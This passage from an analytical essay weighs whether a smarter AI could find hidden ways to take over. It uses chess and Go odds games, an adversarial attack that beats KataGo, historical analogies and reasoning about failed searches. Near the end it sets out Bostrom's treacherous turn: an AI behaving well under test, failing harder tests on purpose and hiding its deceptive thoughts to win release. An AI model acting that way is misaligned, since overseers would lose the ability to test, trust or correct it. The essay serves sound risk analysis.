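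A strongly uncontainable agent also knows facts that we do not, and can use them in plans that we would not recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. She could understand a plan to run cold river water over some surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would give her no reason to think it would work. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets it lose that heat outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. *Strong uncontainability*, which sets the example in the tenth century, points out that even somebody who imagined the exact blueprint by chance would not expect the machine to cool anything, because she would not know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

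The air conditioner example is probably the best illustration in the argument, because it shows how an intelligent person could search honestly and miss a way that exists. But we chose it knowing that air conditioners work, and an obstacle chosen at random might have no such solution. Also, an eleventh-century king who had the blueprint and a full explanation would still have lacked electricity, a compressor and anyone able to make one. The example supports the claim that unseen ways exist and makes it believable that a better-informed mind could find them, but it doesn't support the claim that such a mind could carry them out.

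*Strong uncontainability* also gives arguments on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it, so we should expect that more remain. Earlier generations were wrong about the laws of nature, and we may be too. On the other side, we understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no mind, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The absence of alien visitors is also weak evidence against undiscovered physics that allows travel faster than light, because such travel would make their absence harder to explain.

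So richness comes in degrees, and a defender has to argue for it for each obstacle. "A smarter system would find a way to trick the guard" is much more plausible than "a smarter system would find a way to make gold from lead". *Rich domain* advises people who work on safety to assume that a smarter mind could exploit the tiniest loophole in their reasoning. Like the omnipotence test, this is sensible advice for designers but not evidence that any particular loophole exists.

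### Ideas nobody has had, and ideas nobody could grasp

People who say that a superintelligence would have ideas beyond ours may mean ideas that we haven't thought of but could understand if taught, as the woman in the eleventh century could have learned how an air conditioner works. They may instead mean ideas that we could not understand even if taught, as a chimpanzee could not learn how an air conditioner works.

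In an exchange on *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, one participant argues that a superintelligence's inventions, such as a cure for ageing, could be very surprising yet still understandable if someone taught us. Another replies that this assumes the inventions will be of a kind we can imagine, and that there are already chess endgames we cannot understand. Computers have worked out perfect play for all positions with seven pieces or fewer, and some of the wins take hundreds of moves that even grandmasters cannot explain. The example is fair, though anyone can check that the moves win, even if they could not have found them and cannot explain them.

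In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that humans can understand anything that can be understood, including any idea a superior mind could grasp. A slow computer with enough memory can calculate whatever a fast one can, and Deutsch thinks that the ability to create explanations is similarly general. A machine might think faster than we do or remember more, but people can use computers to make up for both.

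*Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether humans can understand some useful subjects only in the trivial sense that a person with enough paper could carry out another mind's steps one at a time. Deutsch means something stronger, and he may be right, but his claim has less bearing on the takeover argument than it seems to. Even if we could understand a plan after ten years of study, the system would need to keep us confused only until the plan had worked. A defender of the argument does not need ideas that humans could never grasp, only ideas that nobody has had yet, and there are surely many of those.

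If experts search for a way and fail to find one, that is some evidence against a way that people could have thought of, but very little evidence against an idea that no human could have. Defenders who fall back on ideas beyond human grasp make their claim harder to refute, but they can no longer cite the air conditioner as support, because people invented it and can explain it.

### How much room is there above us?

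Extra intelligence helps only if there is something left to improve. *The Power of Intelligence* reports a common view that there is "ample headroom" above humans, and agrees that it would be suspicious to assume we are near the top. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humans began a technological civilisation more or less as soon as they were clever enough, so we are probably close to the stupidest kind of creature that could have done it. The human brain also runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, and neither restriction applies to a data centre.

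In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also guesses that there is a lot of room to do better than humans, but she thinks the amount depends on the task. Machines cannot solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than the best humans do. Forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so no designer, however clever, could make one twice as good. Other problems leave little room because they are so hard. She doubts, for example, that an AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than we can. She expects plenty of room in tasks limited by thinking time, in tasks such as mental arithmetic, where humans use clumsy methods, and in contests where one only has to beat the opponent.

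A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* gives a good reply, which is that people forecast the weather but also find ways to cope with whatever comes, much as an expert pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it. A system could therefore have little room to improve at prediction but a lot of room to improve at achieving its goals. It would still need the means to cope, as people need roofs and coats.

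Grace's more important objection is that even if there is room for much greater intelligence, it may not bring much greater power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge, tools and cooperation that other people built up over thousands of years. An entity twice as clever as any human would not therefore have technology twice as good, because a single mind adds almost nothing to the total. Even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest mathematicians who ever lived, the Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs.

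She also finds little sign that the cleverest people end up in charge. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa is not a major force in the world. A defender might say that all humans are so alike that we can learn nothing from such comparisons. Grace replies that the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the gap between amateur play and random moves may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points. One of her readers answers that studies seldom measure IQs above 130, and that the highest levels of intelligence may matter most.

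Grace's objection is convincing against a single system somewhat cleverer than a person, but much less so against a large population of such systems. Bob's society is powerful because many minds share what they learn, and Grace herself says AI systems may be able to do this better than humans. She thinks the total amount of thinking they do would matter. Systems that together slightly surpassed von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates the question of how much more capable than humans AI can become from the question of how much time and how many resources it would need to get there. The headroom premise helps with only the first question. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see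 how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### "We'd Lose"

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smarter system to find ways that we cannot see, and they make the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first chapter, *Humanity's Special Power*, discusses whether intelligence has a practical ceiling. The sixth, *We'd Lose*, covers the fight between humanity and an AI. It discusses the objection about the laws of physics, how an AI could beat humanity, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, and whether a superintelligence would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage. The question about time concerns execution, so their argument does not rely only on the machine's being clever.

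Jim Rutt, who interviewed Soares, hacked telephone systems in the 1970s. He says that his real skill was pretending to be someone else and talking people into things they were not supposed to do, which he found remarkably easy. He once argued to Yudkowsky that a clever enough computer could do the same, and he recognises the point in the book. His experience is good evidence that a machine inside a computer would not be helpless if it had a telephone line, but weaker evidence that it could keep thousands of people working for it for years. A telephone hacker can hang up and try another number when somebody becomes suspicious.

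The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking summarised the basic argument to Soares as the worry that we are creating minds that may lack good intentions and are "also very powerful". Soares agreed that this was the gist, and added that if such systems do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect. The system's power is a premise in this summary, so the argument relies heavily on the sixth chapter to support it.

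*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a reader with a background in social science and national security, quotes the book's division of the future into a time before, when AI is too weak to kill us, and a time after, when it must never try, "because it would succeed". If "after" means the time when AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, this is close to true by definition, and the real question is whether AI will ever become that powerful and how quickly.

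The reviewer asks why there would be no intermediate period in which an AI might be able to kill us but might also lose. Heavily favoured armies sometimes lose, and brilliant schemes sometimes fail. An AI might, for instance, try to start a nuclear war by faking a missile attack on a country's radar screens, but somebody might notice the deception. One possible reply is that an AI would improve itself too fast for this period to matter, which the reviewer grants would be uniquely threatening. Another is that it would wait until it was sure of winning. The reviewer rejects this because an AI in the middle range would be about as clever as humans, who often strike too early. That is a fair point about some AIs, but others might be patient, and an AI that feared retraining would have to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of acting.

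### Some obstacles and not others

Suppose the woman in the eleventh century had listed what she hoped her descendants would be able to do. They would cool their houses in summer, fly, and talk to people on the other side of the world. They would also turn lead into gold by heating and mixing it, build a mill wheel that turned forever without wind, water or animals, and know a year ahead whether it would rain on the day of the harvest. After nine centuries and with billions of people, her descendants have managed the first three and none of the others. A neighbour who said that nobody could do any of it, because he could not see how, would have been wrong about half the list, and so would a neighbour who said that people so much wiser would surely find a way to do it all.

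The premises support this mixed expectation. Suppose a takeover plan faces eight obstacles, and considerations like these persuade us to give the system a 70% chance of getting past each one. If the chances are independent, the system will almost certainly get past at least one, and we should expect it to surprise us several times. But its chance of getting past all eight is only about 6%.

The true figure may well be higher, since a system clever enough to overcome one obstacle is more likely to overcome the next. The system could also choose a plan that avoids some of the obstacles, but every plan needs electricity.

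## How much does superior intelligence win in real contests?

Both sides argue from contests between a cleverer party and a less clever one. People who expect a takeover point to chess engines and the Spanish conquest of Mexico, while sceptics point to cats that won't obey their owners and the Australian army's failure to cull emus. Chess and Go are the best places to start, because players keep exact scores and can repeat the contest with different handicaps.

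### Chess without a rook

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. If an engine that has given up a rook scores 50% against you, its lead in skill is worth about a rook, at least at that speed of play. Odds games measure how much material a given lead in skill can replace. A critic who says that a superintelligence would have no hands or power stations is describing a handicap, and the question is whether skill could make up for it.

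Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A player who is d points ahead can expect this share of the points, counting a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 400 points raises that to 91%. A typical International Master, the title below grandmaster, is rated about 2400, and the best humans are a little above 2800.

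Sceptics have used these ratings to argue that even a superhuman engine could not beat a grandmaster without its queen. The best engines are rated around 3500. If a pawn is worth 200 points and a queen about ten pawns, an engine without its queen should play like a club player rated 1500, and any grandmaster should beat it easily. The developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero have since built versions specially for odds games. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) rates the version without a queen at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. The sceptics' estimate was therefore at least 500 points too low, though a grandmaster with plenty of time should still win.

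In a more careful test in November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela for prize money. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once. In 31 games that Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 71% of the points. The players' average rating was 2166, and a 71% score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321 with a full set of pieces.

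The same page compares this with blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, mostly played with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. Leela, again starting without its rook, had a performance rating of 2909 in those games. This was almost 600 points higher with the same handicap, because its opponents had less time to think.

| Leela starts without | Time limit | Opponents | Result for Leela |
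|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | Average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | Top-fifty grandmasters, average 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A knight | 90 min + 30 s a move | Two players, rated 2463 and 2081 | 2 wins |
| Two knights | 90 min + 30 s a move | Mostly players aged 12 or 13 | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes another blitz challenge, in which Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. The first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games would win $300. International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second a move. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. The organiser, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse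 with every minute added to the clock.

Small differences in the starting position also matter. Kaufman, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a discussion on a chess forum, cites a survey of blitz games in which Leela began without its queen. A player needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even when Leela had the white pieces, but only 2607 when it had the black ones, so moving first was worth 160 points. Kaufman also thinks that a missing rook is only a slightly bigger handicap than a missing knight, because the usual values of the pieces apply to the end of the game. Similarly, a system attempting a takeover may be less handicapped by lacking a resource it needs only late in its plan, since it has time to acquire it.

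Leela wins these games by keeping the position complicated until the human overlooks something. In Jerusalem, nobody with an accuracy score below 97% beat it from a rook ahead, and some people lost with 90% or more. The people who won found ways to simplify the position. Leela's skill at setting problems for people did not come from playing well in general. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* believes, but is not certain, that the developers train these versions against programs that imitate human players, and that various changes made them hundreds of points stronger in about a year. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a rook down it rates all its moves as hopeless. An engine that has practised against imitation humans can pick the moves that humans answer badly.

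These results should worry critics who think a large material handicap decides a contest. But Leela gives up only a rook. It keeps the rest of its pieces, and its opponent can't add new ones or unplug it. Nobody knows how much intelligence it would take to make up for not controlling physical resources such as power stations, and we can't work that out from chess.

### Two stones and a blind spot

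In Go, the weaker player takes a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before the game starts. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took two stones, worth about 18 points of territory, against KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Some analysts had suggested that six stones might be necessary, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and many experts would have counted a single win as a success. Shin lost the first game and won the next two.

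In the first game, KataGo's second move was so unusual that it made a month of Shin's preparation useless. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying that the move may have been a mistake of about one point, but that he never got to play the game he wanted. In the second game, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board. This left less room for complications, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The winners in Jerusalem had simplified in much the same way.

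Three games are a small sample, and Shin says he is not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones. He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Still, sceptics underestimated how well an engine could play without a queen, and some Go analysts overestimated how many stones a human would need. Even in games with fixed rules and years of records, people are poor at guessing how large a handicap greater skill can overcome.

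A weaker player can also beat a stronger one without a handicap, by finding something the stronger player consistently gets wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how the copy's neural network would respond to any position. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the program played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

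The attacker's best strategy is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. A group of stones that cannot be made safe is lost, but KataGo fails to detect the danger and often estimates a 99% chance of winning until a move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online, and he also won after giving it nine extra stones.

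KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the improved KataGo could resist the original attacker but not new ones. A retrained attacker won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to resist each attacker and a new attacker searched for remaining weaknesses. The last attacker won 42% of games at the same depth of search. They also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to test whether the original kind caused the weakness. It lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack.

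The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the arms race in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions a move, but in only 4% when the program examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program completely.

Someone who knew KataGo's record in 2022 would have predicted that it would beat an opponent who loses to amateurs. Vingean uncertainty is supposed to allow this sort of prediction, but it would have been wrong. KataGo had earned its record against opponents who were trying to play good Go, so the record was a poor guide to how it would do against an opponent doing something else. A superintelligence might have blind spots as well, but it would be rash to rely on them. Wang and colleagues needed a fixed copy of KataGo to train against, for the equivalent of about 2,200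 days on a single graphics processor. People facing a hostile system that changed as it learned might have no such copy, although its developers could look for weaknesses before they released it. A machine that was worse than us at most things might also find a similar weakness in our own defences.

### Can people learn what the machine knows?

The Go expert understood the attack once he had seen it. People have also learned a lot from strong machine play. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on Shin's match, thinks that without ten years of training with AI, humans would have struggled even with three handicap stones.

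*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess without seeing any human games. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns of numbers that corresponded to ideas about chess. They kept the ideas that seemed to be missing from human play and that they could teach to another program, then collected positions in which each idea led AlphaZero to its move. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve some of these positions as puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

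All four grandmasters did better after studying the answers. Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and small. If studying made no difference and each grandmaster were equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve by chance about one time in sixteen. Some of the improvement may also have come from getting used to the puzzles.

The study is still good evidence that experts can learn some superhuman ideas that nobody had thought of before. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is both new and learnable, because the researchers deliberately selected teachable ideas. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network, so a good part of what AlphaZero knows is already familiar to people. But the grandmasters had the answers in front of them and no opponent trying to mislead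 them. In a real game, they would have to understand AlphaZero's idea before the game ended for it to affect the result.

### Cortés in Mexico

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with roughly five hundred soldiers. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, which ruled millions of people. The story appeals to people who expect an AI takeover, because a tiny group with abilities that the locals had never seen ended up in charge.

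Cortés planned and bargained well, but he also had much help. The Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs supplied tens of thousands of warriors, along with food and porters. Smallpox reached the capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its people, including the new emperor. The Spaniards also had steel, horses and cannon, and they built ships to control the lake around the city. Even so, the Aztecs drove them out in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of them, and the survivors needed refuge in a friendly city.

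The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs cannot show how much a cleverer mind would gain, because the two sides had the same kind of brain and roughly equal intelligence, while almost everything else differed. It does show that a small group can take over a large society without bringing its own workforce, if that society is divided and some of its members want help against the others. This weakens the objection that an AI system would need millions of people, because some people might work for it willingly. But someone who defends the comparison by likening smallpox to an engineered virus, or steel to some future invention, still has to explain how the system would get these things. Smallpox arrived by accident in 1520 with a second Spanish expedition, which had come to arrest Cortés, and Europeans had taken centuries to develop his weapons.

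We also remember Cortés because he won. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, another Spaniard with similar weapons, marched about three hundred men into Florida, and only four of them lived to reach Mexico. Any estimate of the chances of such expeditions should include his expedition too.

### Einstein's cat and the emus

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argues in the other direction. He says Stephen Hawking could study cats for the rest of his career and still not persuade an unwilling one to get into a carrier. Anticipating the objection that Hawking was disabled, Cegłowski then considers Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein would have to use force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might resist him quite well.

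The example of Einstein and the cat involves a huge gap in intelligence, unlike the conquest of Mexico. It shows that understanding a creature does not always allow you to persuade it. But millions of people do get their cats to the vet by shutting the doors, putting food in the carrier or wrapping the cat in a towel, and trying another method if one fails. Einstein fails only if he has no tools and just a few minutes. Hawking would have asked somebody else to do it. Asking people for help matters more for AI than anything the cat does, because people, unlike cats, understand promises, threats and wages.

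Cegłowski uses the example of emus to argue that even groups of people with technology can fail against less intelligent animals. In his version, Australian troops in trucks with machine guns set out to massacre the birds in the 1930s, and the emus scattered, adopted guerrilla tactics and won. The actual campaign, in 1932, was smaller. A few soldiers with two machine guns spent some weeks shooting at about twenty thousand emus that were eating wheat in Western Australia, and left after killing perhaps a thousand.

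This is a fair example of intelligence failing against numbers and open country, but the Australians were not trying very hard. They wanted to protect a harvest cheaply, and farmers later had more success with bounties and fences. On King Island and Kangaroo Island, where the birds could not escape, hunting and fire had wiped out the local emus a century earlier. People had the same advantage in intelligence over emus on the islands as on the mainland, but the terrain and how long they kept at it were different.

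### When skill prevails

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on LessWrong, claims that an AI system could defeat us without magic powers if it were slightly and consistently better at making decisions. Its example is the team computer game Dota 2. The essay supposes that every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A player at the top of the scale is about 12,000 points above the average, so their odds against an average player are 3^8, or about 6,500 to 1.

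The essay is right that small advantages add up when there are many chances to use them. Suppose a system wins 55% of its encounters with us. If it needs to win most of 101 encounters, it has about an 84% chance of succeeding, and with 1,001 encounters it is almost certain to succeed. But if it must win ten in a row because a single failure would expose it, its chance is about 0.25%. So a system that slowly outcompetes human businesses could survive many bad decisions, while a single bad decision may be enough to stop one that plots in secret. The secretive system could improve its chances by making attempts that nobody would notice if they failed, such as sending thousands of fraudulent emails.

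The Dota calculation also assumes that both teams start with the same resources. Leela's results show that much greater skill can make up for a surprisingly large shortage of resources, but how much it can make up for depends heavily on how long the players have to think. An AI system would probably think much faster than people, which gives it an advantage when they must decide within minutes. It gains less from speed in a siege that lasts for months, because its opponents have time to consult each other and correct their mistakes.

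Known rules help because they make practice easy. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, each a real game with a definite result. A system trying to take over the world would have no equally accurate simulation to practise in. It could practise parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers, where it learns at once whether it has succeeded. It would have much less experience of keeping a power grid running with workers who had just discovered the takeover.

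Practice and feedback help the weaker side too. Xiong had a losing record on his first day against Leela, and Shin came back after losing his first game. Both could try again because they had lost only a game. People could learn from a failed takeover in the same way, but a successful one might leave nobody able to use the lesson.

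## When does failing to see a way show that there is none?

Critics who say that an AI system could not keep the power stations running without people often infer that there is no method from their own failure to think of one. People who reply that a smarter system would find a way are disputing this inference. Philosophers of religion have argued about the same inference for more than forty years and have worked out fairly precisely when it is sound.

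### The fawn and the needle

In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe imagined a fawn that is burned in a distant forest fire and lies in agony for days before it dies. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would presumably allow this only for some greater good. Rowe could find no such good, so he concluded that there probably was none, and therefore no God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* calls reasoning from "we see no X" to "there is no X" a noseeum inference. The philosopher Stephen Wykstra took the name from the no-see-um, a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

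Wykstra argued in a 1984 reply to Rowe that "I see none" supports "there is none" only if we would probably see one if it existed. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism* (2012), illustrate this with a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, looks at it carefully, sees no viruses and prepares to use it. The patient should object, because the needle would look clean whether or not there were viruses on it. The same inspection would be excellent evidence that there was no wasp on the needle.

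The condition applies only to strong evidence, by which Wykstra and Perrine mean evidence that can move a person from undecided to nearly certain, say from 50% to 99%. Weaker evidence can fail the condition and still make a claim more likely. If you glimpse your next card and see only that it is red, the chance that it is the jack of hearts doubles from one in 52 to one in 26, but it is still unlikely to be that card.

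They also distinguish whether a failed search is strong evidence from whether the searcher is entitled to treat it as strong. An engineer might have searched so well that she would have found almost any way to run the grid without people, and yet be unable to know this. To persuade a defender of the takeover argument, she has to give some reason to think that she would have found a way if one existed.

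Another philosopher, Justin McBrayer, objected that Wykstra's condition would rule out good evidence. He imagined a man who receives a lottery ticket without knowing how many tickets there are, then learns that there are a million, which gives him an excellent reason to think he will lose. But he would have received the same news if he were about to win, so the condition seems to imply that the news is no evidence that he will lose. Wykstra and Perrine answer that the condition is about probabilities. Suppose the man had thought it equally likely that the lottery had one ticket or a million. A win would then most likely come from the one-ticket lottery, so the news meets the condition because he would be very unlikely to hear it if he were going to win.

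Their answer matters here because critics often point out that something has never been done. For instance, nobody has ever run a national grid without repair crews. Such a fact can be evidence that the thing is impossible, but its strength depends on how likely somebody would have been to do it by now if it were possible. Hardly anybody has tried to run a grid this way, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds.

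### How far a failed search should move us

Let p be the probability that a way exists before anyone looks, and d the chance that we would have found a way if one existed. If we look and find nothing, the new probability is

P(a way exists, given that we found none) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The formula assumes that searchers never think they have found a way when they haven't. The table shows the results for people who start at 50% and at 90%.

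| Chance that we would have found a way if one existed | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

If we had a 95% chance of finding a way if one existed, then failing to find one should lower an undecided person's probability that a way exists from 50% to about 5%. If we had only a 10% chance, it should fall to about 47%. So the weak form of the reply, that our failure to see a way is poor evidence that there is none, is correct when this chance, d, is small and wrong when d is large. A failed search never raises the probability that a way exists, and a useless search leaves it unchanged.

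The right-hand column shows why a thorough search may fail to settle an argument. After experts have searched well and found nothing, someone who was already fairly sure that a way exists can reasonably still give it a 31% chance, while someone who was undecided gives it 5%. They agree about the search, so the difference comes entirely from what they believed before it.

Defenders are right that some ways would escape any search we could make today. No search in the eleventh century would have found the air conditioner, for example, because it relies on facts that nobody knew then. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a way, if there is one, relies only on known facts, and that experts would find 95% of such ways and none of the others. Then d, the chance that they would find a way if there is one, is 57%. If we started with an even chance that a way exists, their failure to find one lowers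 it to about 30%.

More failed searches strengthen the case that there is no way only if they look in different places. If a way is 50% likely to exist, and five independent teams would each have a 30% chance of finding it if it did, their five failures lower that 50% to about 14%. If the teams all went to the same universities and miss the same things, the probability may stay near the 41% that one failure gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of evidence that stops accumulating. The first sunrise after a night refutes the theory that the earth goes round the sun while always turning the same face towards it. The next thousand sunrises are no further evidence against the earth going round the sun, because they fit with an earth that spins.

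Defenders who say there are many ways past an obstacle also have to explain why nobody can name one. If there were twenty ways, and we had an independent 10% chance of noticing each, we would miss all twenty only about 12% of the time, and the chance would be even smaller if there were more. A defender can reply that all twenty are hidden for the same reason, for example because they all depend on one undiscovered piece of biology, but that is a more specific claim and needs its own evidence.

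Nobody knows the value of d for most of the obstacles in this debate, but people can sometimes estimate it. Software testers, for example, plant known faults in a program and count how many the reviewers find. To estimate how well experts find ways round technical obstacles, a researcher could collect problems that engineers solved between 1950 and 2000 and check how often experts had described the eventual solution, or anything like it, ten years before the problem was solved. A low rate would support the weak form much better than a general appeal to human ignorance does.

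Critics also argue by refuting one proposed plan after another and concluding that all such plans would fail. This is an inference from a sample, and Rowe reasoned similarly in later versions of his argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to a gardener who grows hot peppers and has never seen one flower in early spring. She can reasonably conclude that hot peppers do not flower then if she has grown many kinds, but not if she has grown only habaneros. The plans that critics examine are ones that people thought of and published, usually to illustrate a point, so they are a poor sample of what a superintelligence might try.

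### Undercutting an objection without rebutting it

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two ways of defeating an argument. Suppose you have seen many swans, all white, and conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. His testimony is a rebutting defeater, because it gives you a reason to think your conclusion is false. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's testimony is an undercutting defeater, because it stops Herbert's word from counting as a reason. It doesn't give you a reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

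The weak form is an undercutting defeater. If the defender is right that we would probably see no way to run the grid without people even if there were one, the critic's argument fails, but the defender has given no reason to think that a way exists. As McGrath points out in *Undercutting Defeat*, a defeater can also reduce the support for a belief without removing it.

Pollock says that once Simon has discredited Herbert, your original argument from all those white swans is as good as it was before Herbert spoke. Likewise, a defender who undercuts an objection only restores his original case, whether that was a strong argument or just a story.

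Wykstra's kind of answer to Rowe is called sceptical theism, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an atheist can consistently accept its claims. She can agree that we would probably fail to see God's reasons if he had any, and still disbelieve in God on other grounds or for lack of evidence. Similarly, someone who thinks a takeover is extremely unlikely can fully accept the weak form.

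The strong form of the reply is that a smarter system would find a way, so we can ignore the obstacle. This is a much stronger claim, and human ignorance cannot support it. It requires evidence that a way exists, that the system would find it, and that the system could carry it out. Such evidence is sometimes available, as when Wang and colleagues produced a method of beating KataGo and won with it.

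Undercutting one objection also leaves the critic's other objections unanswered. Draper (2014), in *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA* (Wykstra's acronym for his condition), makes this point about Rowe. Draper grants that our inability to explain certain evils is not strong evidence against God, but argues that the evils themselves may still be. The critic of the takeover story can say something similar. Tens of millions of people now keep the AI industry supplied, and many of them do jobs no robot can yet do. This is true regardless of what the critic can imagine. It makes a takeover that kills everybody harder to carry out, and the weak form does not answer it.

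### Danaher's comparison

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), noticed that Bostrom argues much as sceptical theists do. Danaher writes as a sympathiser who wants to "debug" the argument for AI risk, and he thinks legitimate concerns about AI can survive his criticism.

Bostrom makes this move in answering an obvious proposal for keeping AI safe. The builders keep a new system in a closed simulated environment, a "box", and test it many times in realistic situations. If it always behaves well, they let it out. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly system might behave well in the box so that they will let it out, then turn on them when they can no longer stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. The system might deliberately fail the harder tests to hide how capable it had become. It might even let its makers destroy it,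 having worked out that they would then build another system with similar goals. Bostrom allows that people may briefly be able to catch the system when it first thinks of deceiving them, but he adds that it might quickly learn to hide those thoughts.

Rowe infers that some suffering is pointless because it seems pointless, and the testers infer that a machine is benevolent because it seems benevolent. The sceptical theist and Bostrom both reject the step from "seems" to "is" because a mind much greater than ours may have plans we cannot follow. Danaher thinks Bostrom means this objection to be far-reaching, because Bostrom uses it against several proposals for controlling AI and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly.

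Critics of sceptical theism say that such a block is hard to limit to the case it was meant for. Suppose you find a child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding to death. You should obviously help, but if we cannot tell whether suffering serves some greater good, you cannot rule out that helping would prevent that good. Danaher sees a parallel in AI. If a clever enough system could hide its cleverness, one may already be doing so. He wonders whether Google's self-driving car, or Watson, the IBM computer that won a television quiz, might be biding its time.

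Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. One is that Bostrom's position is absurd. We constantly infer how a machine will behave from how it has behaved, and mostly this works. Refusing to do so for AI looks like a narrower version of David Hume's argument that we cannot infer tomorrow's sunrise from past ones, which everybody rightly ignores in daily life. He blames an "absurdly low modal standard", meaning that people in this debate treat far-fetched scenarios as important merely because they are possible for a being with such great powers.

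The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right and should be much more frightened than he is. The possibilities we can imagine are a small and perhaps unrepresentative fraction of those open to a superintelligence. In that case we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made its treacherous turn. Pointing to the benefits of AI would not rebut this, because we could not tell whether a system that benefits us now will do so in the long run. Danaher does not choose between the two conclusions, but asks the participants to decide what standard a claim about possibility should have to meet.

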